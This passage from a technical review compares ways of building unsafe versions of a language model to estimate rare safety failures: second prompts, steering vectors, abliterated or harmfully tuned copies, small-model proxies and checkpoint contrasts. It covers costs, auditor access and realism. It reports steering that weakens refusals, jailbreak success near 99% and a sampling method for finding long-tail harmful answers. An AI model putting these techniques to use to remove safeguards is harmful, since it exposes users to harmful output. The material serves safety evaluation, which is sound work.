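Liu and colleagues timed proxy-tuned Llama 2 models against directly tuned ones of the same size. They generated 100 answers at each of three combinations of prompt and answer length. The table gives the average time per answer in seconds.

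| Prompt and answer length, in tokens | 13B | 13B with two 7B proxies | 70B | 70B with two 7B proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 512 | 16.35 | 41.55 | 55.73 | 88.17 |
| 512 and 8 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 1.26 | 1.79 |
| 8 and 8 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.40 |

With the proxies, the 13B model took 2.3 to 2.5 times as long to run, and the 70B model took 1.4 to 1.6 times as long. Both exceed the estimates of 2.08 and 1.20, because small models run more slowly than you would expect from their size. In the first row, each 7B pass took about 29% as long as a 70B pass, although the model is a tenth of the size. Some of the work for each token, such as starting the calculation for each layer, probably doesn't shrink in proportion to the parameter count.

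Liu and colleagues ran the three models one after another, but in a pilot test with each model on its own GPU, proxy-tuning took about as long as running a directly tuned model. Running them in parallel helps a defender whose users are waiting for an answer, although it uses three GPUs instead of one. An evaluator who pays by the GPU-hour would spend less by running the 13B set-up on a single GPU, at about 2.4 times the ordinary cost instead of 3 times.

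Si and colleagues provide the best timings for second prompts. They tested ROSE, a defence that runs the model again under a prompt for bad behaviour and subtracts the resulting logits. ROSE's answers were slightly longer than ordinary ones, so the last column corrects for length.

| Model | Ordinary answer | ROSE answer | Ratio | Ratio per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.62 s | 19.31 s | 2.24 | 2.04 |
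| Mistral 7B | 8.93 s | 18.69 s | 2.09 | 1.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.14 s | 20.38 s | 2.01 | 1.96 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.57 s | 68.62 s | 2.11 | 2.00 |

As predicted, processing per token almost exactly doubled and memory use barely rose. On Llama 2 7B, ROSE's peak memory use was about 1 GB above ordinary generation, mostly to hold the second context. A second copy of the model would have needed another 26 GB at the precision used in the test.

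Simple steering added almost no delay per token in Si and colleagues' timings, although they list delay as a drawback of editing activations. With contrastive activation addition, which adds a fixed vector at one layer, the time per token stayed within 2% of normal on all four models. But steering changed the length of the answers. One steering vector increased Mistral's average answer from 311 tokens to 500, which raised the time per answer by 61%. A more elaborate method, which multiplies activations by matrices computed in advance, took 8% to 15% longer per token and needed 9% to 11% more memory.

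These timings appear to come from generating one answer at a time, which leaves much of a GPU idle. Evaluators usually generate many answers together, so their timings should be closer to the estimates from parameter counts.

### Avoiding the second pass

Mixing two distributions requires computing both before choosing each token. Reweighting can be done after the answer is finished, when the target model can compute the probability of every token in it in one pass.

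In timings by Liu and colleagues, lengthening the 13B model's prompt from 8 to 512 tokens added about 0.07 seconds, while lengthening its answer by the same amount added 16 seconds. Reading takes about as much arithmetic as writing, but it is faster because the GPU can process all the tokens in parallel. The importance-sampling correction therefore adds very little time if an evaluator samples from a steered model without mixing.

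The same shortcut helps with choosing a proposal distribution. Angell and colleagues search over steering strengths, mixing weights and points at which to switch back to the target. If there are five options for each, there are 125 combinations. Comparing them on answers already collected requires running the model on each answer only six times, once at each strength and once without steering. The probabilities for every mixing weight and switching point can be calculated from those six runs.

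Switching early to the target alone also reduces the compute needed for generation. If a program mixes two distributions for only the first 10 tokens of a 300-token answer, the extra compute falls from 100% to about 3%.

Liu and colleagues considered a similar saving for proxy-tuning, which changed the large model's preferred token at only 14% to 25% of positions, depending on the test. But using the proxies for only the first few tokens had limited success, because the untuned large model tended to repeat itself endlessly. This should be less of a problem if the evaluator's target is already tuned and can finish an answer by itself.

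### When a slower sampler is cheaper

The total cost of an estimate is

B + N · (c + j),

where B is the cost of building the unsafe distribution, N is the number of samples, c is the cost of generating one and j is the cost of judging it. Here the unit is the compute that the target takes to write one answer, so ordinary sampling has B = 0 and c = 1.

If we leave out the costs of building the distribution and judging the samples, a method that needs a tenth as many samples is cheaper as long as each sample costs less than ten times as much. Angell and colleagues used 1,000 samples per request instead of 10,000. The next table assumes that the program mixes the two distributions throughout each answer, so c = 2.

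| Cost of judging one answer | 10,000 ordinary samples | 1,000 mixed samples | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 times |
| 0.25 | 12,500 | 2,250 | 5.6 times |
| 1 | 20,000 | 3,000 | 6.7 times |
| 10 | 110,000 | 12,000 | 9.2 times |

The second pass matters less when the judge uses more compute, because both methods use the same amount to judge each answer. For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues used a judge based on a 2-billion-parameter model, smaller than all but one of their targets. For sycophancy and hallucination, they ran the much larger GPT-OSS-120B twice per answer. They point out that more advanced judges would increase the compute needed for evaluation and strengthen the case for methods that need fewer samples.

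Building a steering vector takes little compute. Computing the refusal direction requires only 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests. The search for a proposal covered a tenth of the test requests, so it would add about 10% to the sampling compute if it used as many samples per request as the main run. An evaluator studying a single request would have to run the whole search to get one estimate.

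Tuning a model takes much more compute. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much compute as processing it without training. Suppose an evaluator tunes a model on 10,000 examples of 300 tokens each and goes through them twice. That is 6 million training tokens, equivalent to processing 18 million tokens without training. For a 7B model, this takes as much compute as generating 6,000 answers of 300 tokens from a 70B target. Tuning a copy of the 70B model would take as much as generating 60,000 such answers.

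If both constructions reduced the number of samples tenfold, the small pair would save as much as it cost to build after about 700 samples from the unsafe distribution, and the full-size copy after 7,500, leaving out judging costs. Nobody has shown that a small pair achieves such a reduction, so the first figure is optimistic. In a large evaluation, the running cost soon matters more than either break-even point. With 1,000 samples for each of 313 requests, tuning the 70B copy would make up less than 10% of the total cost.

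A developer may lack the hardware for an option even when the total compute is manageable. Liu and colleagues tuned their 7B and 13B models on four GPUs, but used 256 of Google's TPU chips for the 70B model. Using an earlier checkpoint avoids this hardware requirement because the developer has already trained it.

### Limited access for auditors and attackers

If a service returns only text, an outside auditor can see whether the model complies when told to misbehave, but not how likely the model would be to produce the same text without the instruction.

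A few log-probabilities per token are only slightly more useful, because rare failures often begin with tokens outside the top few. In their GPT-3.5 test, Liu and colleagues had to exclude 1.8% of the multiple-choice questions because none of the answer letters appeared among the five tokens returned. A token that starts a one-in-a-million failure is much less likely than an answer letter to be among those five.

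If a token is missing from the list, the auditor knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the fifth token. The auditor can use this to calculate an upper limit on the probability of a particular harmful answer, but the limit may be thousands of times too high. Choosing only from the listed tokens would break the support condition for importance sampling.

Steering a model from outside the service that hosts it can be expensive, even if the service returns full logits. After each token, the auditor's program has to combine the distributions, choose a token and send the longer text back. A 300-token answer to a 100-token conversation takes 300 requests totaling 74,850 tokens, unless the service stores the earlier text between requests. A second prompt more than doubles the total. The service also has to let the auditor continue a partly written answer.

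Matching vocabularies is less of an obstacle. Liu and colleagues note that developers often publish the tokenizers of closed models, including GPT-4's, so an auditor can look for small models with the same vocabulary. Liu and colleagues also encourage developers to share output probabilities, which would let customers adapt a model without seeing its weights.

The same access would help attackers, but restricting it hinders auditors more. An attacker needs only one useful harmful answer and can recognise it from the text. To measure a failure rate, an auditor needs accurate probabilities for every sampled answer, including those that begin with very unlikely tokens. Returning only five log-probabilities therefore prevents the measurement but still lets attackers try jailbreaks that work through text alone.

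Withholding an open-weight model's earlier checkpoint also hinders auditors more than attackers. Auditors can build a substitute, but they then have to decide which failure to look for.

The developer of a closed model could give approved auditors full logits and access to the earlier checkpoint without making either public. It could instead run the combined models on its own servers and return only the sampled answers and their importance weights. The second arrangement would reveal less about the models, but the auditor would have to trust the developer's calculations or find an independent way to check them.

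## What each construction does to capability and realism

The construction that needs the fewest resources may still produce poor samples. Their usefulness depends on how often the unsafe distribution misbehaves, how coherent and capable it remains, and how likely its outputs are under the target model. A construction can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Si and colleagues recorded an extreme case while testing spectral editing, a method that adjusts a model's activations to make it more truthful. On Llama 3.1 70B, the edit cut the model's refusal rate on HarmBench from 88% to zero. The model's score for open-ended answers, on a scale of 1 to 10, also fell from 8.95 to 1.00, so it had probably stopped writing sensible text. They counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which gibberish doesn't contain, so an evaluator who relied on that count would think the edit had made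 the model fully compliant.

The edited model still answered 61.7% of MMLU questions correctly, down from 63.8% before the edit. A version of the edit aimed at reducing bias raised the MMLU score to 72.2%, but the open-ended score fell to 1.8. Multiple-choice scores can therefore stay high even when the model's longer text is severely damaged.

An answer's coherence also doesn't always match its likelihood under the target. A fluent answer may be in a style the target rarely uses, and a looping answer can have a high average token probability because a model readily predicts text it has just repeated.

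### Capability under steering

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) compared three ways of steering Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. A system prompt told the model to hide a mistake it had made or to dismiss a distressed user, and steering then pushed it back towards honesty or compassion. Because the steering was towards safe behaviour, the results are only indirect evidence about unsafe steering, although both use the same operation on the activations.

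For each trait, a simple classifier learned to separate the model's activations on good and bad answers. It supplied both a steering direction and a boundary between the two kinds of activation. The three methods use them differently:

- **Uniform steering** adds the same vector at every token.
- **Target projection** changes only tokens on the bad side of the boundary, moving them all to one fixed position on the good side.
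- **Mirror projection** also changes only those tokens, but moves each one in proportion to its distance from the boundary.

GPT-OSS-120B scored the answers from 0 to 100. For each method, Herbster and colleagues looked for the settings that gave the highest trait score while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence. The table gives the results for Llama, whose MMLU score without steering was 82.2%.

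| Prompt and steering | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU change | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Bad prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Bad prompt, uniform steering | 75 | 89 | −13 | 78 | 87 | −7 |
| Bad prompt, target projection | 77 | 87 | −16 | 75 | 91 | −4 |
| Bad prompt, mirror projection | 62 | 89 | −3 | 71 | 95 | 0 |

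The coherence requirement didn't prevent knowledge loss. All three honesty settings scored between 87 and 89 for coherence, but their MMLU losses ranged from 3 to 16 points.

Uniform steering reduced capability the most overall. It lowered scores on all three capability benchmarks, and at high strengths its MMLU score fell below 25%, about the level of guessing. Target projection preserved capability on Qwen, but when steering Llama towards honesty it lost even more on MMLU than uniform steering did. Ordinary text on Llama fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the method altered many tokens that needed no correction.

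Mirror projection's small losses may partly reflect weaker steering, since it restored less honesty than the other two methods. A fairer comparison would first match the methods on trait score. The gap was smaller on MASK, a separate honesty benchmark, where mirror projection raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 75.5% and uniform steering raised it to 77.1%.

Lost capability can also look like a change in behaviour. In a game where two impostors must deceive the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% with target projection and to 80% with mirror projection. Herbster and colleagues left uniform steering out of this test so that poor play couldn't explain the result. But target projection had lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, so impostors playing worse may explain part of its larger effect. The same confusion could affect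 a safety evaluation if a damaged model failed at a harmful task that the target model could complete.

Qwen's results show that coherent text can still be unlike the target model's own. Under the two selective methods, its honesty-steered answers scored 92 and 93 for coherence, close to the normal 95. But when Herbster and colleagues measured how improbable the first 50 tokens were for unsteered Qwen with the honest prompt, the steered answers were about as improbable as the dishonest ones.

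Long conversations made the differences between methods clearer. Over ten turns of compassion steering on Llama, the share of four-token sequences repeated within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% with uniform steering but stayed stable with mirror projection. At high strengths, uniform steering also lengthened single answers from about 360 tokens to 1,000, which would make importance weights more uneven.

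Careful tuning probably limited the damage in these tests. Si and colleagues used fixed-vector steering with settings from earlier work. A vector meant to make answers more truthful lowered Mistral's open-ended score from 8.2 to 1.7 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 9.0 to 6.4.

### Harmless steering that weakens refusals

Steering can change behaviour unrelated to its purpose. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used harmless data to build two vectors for purposes a developer might reasonably have. One made the model refuse less, and was built from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with a refusing and a compliant opening. The other made the model follow the JSON format more reliably, and was built from 400 requests for JSON output.

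Both vectors worked as intended on three older models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. On Gemma, for example, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of valid JSON outputs rose from 69% to 81%. But the steered models were also easier to misuse when tested on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Combining steering with automated jailbreaks raised the attack success rate to nearly 99% in some cases.

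The compliance vector's result is unsurprising because the vector was built to reduce refusals. The JSON vector is stronger evidence of a side effect because its training data had nothing to do with refusing. Xiong and colleagues trace both effects to the first few tokens, where steering made non-refusal openings more likely. For instance, an answer that starts with JSON's opening bracket can't start with an apology.

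An evaluator who steers for sycophancy could therefore also weaken refusals, then mistake the resulting harm for a consequence of sycophancy. Steering with an unrelated vector at the same strength would be a useful control. A random vector might serve as that control, since Xiong and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which even random directions could break a model's safety. Steering can also strengthen refusals. In tests by Si and colleagues, the truthfulness vector raised Mistral's refusals on HarmBench from 67.5% to 79%.

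### What unrealistic failures cost in samples

Importance sampling can correct for an unsafe distribution that fails too often, but it needs more samples when the failures are unlike the target's. Write q\* for the ideal proposal, which produces only the target's harmful outputs in their true proportions, and q for the proposal in use. The result from Chatterjee and Diaconis then gives roughly

samples needed ≈ exp(KL(q\* ‖ q)).

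For plain sampling, q is the target. If the target's probability of harm is Q, each harmful output is 1/Q times as likely under q\* as under the target, so the divergence is log(1/Q). For a one-in-10,000 event, that is 9.2 nats, which means about exp(9.2), or 10,000, samples. A proposal with a divergence of 6.2 nats would need about 500.

The divergence splits exactly into two parts:

KL(q\* ‖ q) = log(1/r) + KL(q\* ‖ q's harmful outputs).

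Here r is the share of the proposal's outputs that are harmful. The first term depends only on r, and the second on how closely the proposal's harmful outputs match the target's. The table applies this to a one-in-10,000 event, with invented values in the last three rows.

| Proposal | Harmful share | Frequency term | Realism term | Total | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0 | 9.2 | 10,000 |
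| Occasional, realistic failures | 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 100 |
| Frequent, less realistic failures | 1 in 3 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 500 |
| Frequent, unrealistic failures | 1 in 3 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 10,000 |

The proposal that fails in a third of its answers, but less realistically, needs five times as many samples as the one that fails once in 100 answers. In the last row, poor realism cancels the whole advantage over plain sampling. Over a 200-token answer, a mismatch of 8.1 nats averages only 0.04 nats per token.

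This idealised calculation assumes that the log weights stay close to their average. It marks only the point where an estimate starts to become usable, since 10,000 plain samples would contain just one harmful answer on average. The 500 samples that Angell and colleagues report for events of this rarity would correspond to 6.2 nats if the formula held exactly. An evaluator can't calculate the realism term without already having a good sample of the target's rare failures.

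The usual realism checks also measure the reverse of what the formula depends on, which is how likely the target's failures are under the proposal. Skapars and Manino, like Herbster and colleagues, measured how likely the altered model's outputs were under the unaltered one, which reveals strange wording. An unsafe version that produced "numbskull" in ordinary sentences would pass this check even if it almost never produced "buffoon", the target's more common insult.

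### The typical distortion of each construction

Each construction tends to go wrong in its own way. The last column separates what researchers have measured from what is inferred.

| Construction | Typical distortion | Likely effect on an evaluation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second prompt | The model acts out a stereotype | Blatant failures hide subtle ones | Unusual wording measured, stereotyped behaviour inferred |
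| Steering vector | Repetition, lost knowledge and incoherence | The model seems less dangerous than it is | Measured, mostly when steering towards good traits |
| Less safe copy | Habits picked up from harmful training data | Failures have the wrong style or proportions | Signs of it measured on GPT-2, inferred for current models |
| Small pair's logit difference | The small model's mistakes | Harmful answers are less competent than the target's would be | Measured on maths and code, inferred for harm |
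| Earlier checkpoint | Exaggerated training details, then incoherent or unhelpful text | Rare details look common | Exaggeration measured, incoherence reported, lost helpfulness inferred |

For prompts, the evidence on wording comes from BLOOM-WILT, where the prompted model's replies were unusual for the target. Subtracting a prompted distribution can also reduce refusals. Si and colleagues found that ROSE, which uses this method, raised Mistral's refusals on HarmBench from 67.5% to 82.5% but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 88% to 70%. They suspect that unsafe responses are particularly hard to elicit from Llama 3 models. If the model refuses even under the bad prompt, subtracting that distribution would remove refusals. ROSE also cut the 70B model's MMLU score from 63.8% to 48.8%, so adjusting only the output can still reduce capability.

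The distortion from a less safe copy depends on the method used to make it. A copy tuned on toxic comments also picks up their style, as the loss of fluency in *DExperts* suggests. An abliterated copy should avoid this problem because it isn't trained on harmful text, but it may still comply more directly than the target does when the target's safety training fails.

A pair of small models could make harmful answers look safer by adding factual errors. In proxy-tuning, the combined model inherited some of the small model's weakness at maths, and the same could happen with dangerous technical advice. A judge that checks only willingness to comply would miss these errors, while one that checks accuracy would underestimate the target model's capability.

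Amplifying a checkpoint difference exaggerates whatever training added, even trivial details such as the invented Dr. Rodriguez. If the earlier checkpoint is a base model, reversing the difference too far should remove the target's helpfulness along with its caution.

### Sampling more widely from the target itself

An evaluator can avoid all these distortions by sampling only from the target. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, propose a way to make this cheaper, called Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS). Most answers to a harmful request are near-identical refusals, so PDPS discards repetitive ones before they are finished. To produce 16 answers, it works as follows:

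1. Draw 1,024 openings of 64 tokens each from the target.
2. Keep 256 that are probable but differ from one another in meaning, and extend each by 64 tokens.
3. Keep 64 of these by the same rule and extend each by 128 tokens.
4. Keep 16 and extend each by up to 256 tokens.

The program uses the target's own activations to measure differences in meaning, and it doesn't use a safety judge to choose which answers to keep. It can therefore find kinds of failure that a judge would miss. Every token comes from the target's ordinary distribution, so the target could give any finished answer to a user.

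Hajra and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of 100 harmful requests. The next table shows the average results. The token counts assume every answer reaches the 512-token limit.

| Method | Finished answers per request | Tokens generated | Requests with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 16 | 8,192 | 45% |
| Plain sampling | 64 | 32,768 | 70% |
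| PDPS | 16 | 94,208 | 83% |
| PDPS | 64 | 106,496 | 96.3% |
| Plain sampling | 1,024 | 524,288 | 96.5% |

With 64 finished answers, PDPS found nearly as many failures as 1,024 plain samples, in 8% to 29% of the time, depending on the model and answer length. Comparing equal numbers of finished answers is less fair, because plain sampling could have finished 184 answers with the tokens PDPS used to produce 16. Having fewer answers still helps when people have to read them.

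The varied failures also made better training data. Hajra and colleagues tuned a model to avoid the harmful answers each method had found, then tested it with 64 plain samples per request. The share of requests that produced harmful answers fell from 75% to 24% after training on PDPS's answers, and to 36% after training on plain sampling's.

The high success rates may depend partly on the requests and the judge. Hajra and colleagues found harmful answers to 98–100% of requests after 1,024 samples from Qwen2.5-7B. Angell and colleagues found harmful answers to only 64% of their requests after 10,000 samples from the same model.

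PDPS is much weaker when failures are very rare. On one set of requests to Qwen3-32B, 1,024 plain samples produced harmful answers for 56% of requests, and PDPS did for 43%. With a short compliant phrase added to each request, PDPS reached 100% and 64 plain samples reached 99%, so changing the prompt helped far more than seeking variety. For a one-in-a-million failure, 1,024 openings give at most about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A second distribution is still necessary to find failures that rare, or to measure how often a rare failure occurs without a huge number of samples. PDPS can't measure this because it deliberately keeps unusual answers, which changes how often each kind appears.

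Raising the sampling temperature is another way to get variety from the target alone. Hajra and colleagues found that this exposed more failures up to a point, after which the text became incoherent. Flattening the probabilities creates a second distribution without an extra pass through a model. An evaluator could use this distribution as a proposal for importance sampling, although it makes incoherent text more likely along with harmful text.

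### Comparing the constructions on equal terms

No published benchmark appears to run all five constructions on the same target model. Si and colleagues come closest. They tested prompts, activation steering and a subtracted prompt on the same four models, but used all of them for defence and included no small proxy, harmfully tuned copy or checkpoint contrast. Differences between the results reported for each construction may therefore come from the models, requests or judges rather than the constructions themselves.

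A useful benchmark would adjust each construction's strength until all of them produced harmful answers equally often, then compare coherence, long-form ability and the accuracy of the estimated failure rates. Plain sampling can reliably measure the rates of failures that occur about once in a thousand answers, so the estimates could be checked against those. This would at least show which constructions reproduce the target model's own failures before anyone uses them to estimate rates too low to check.
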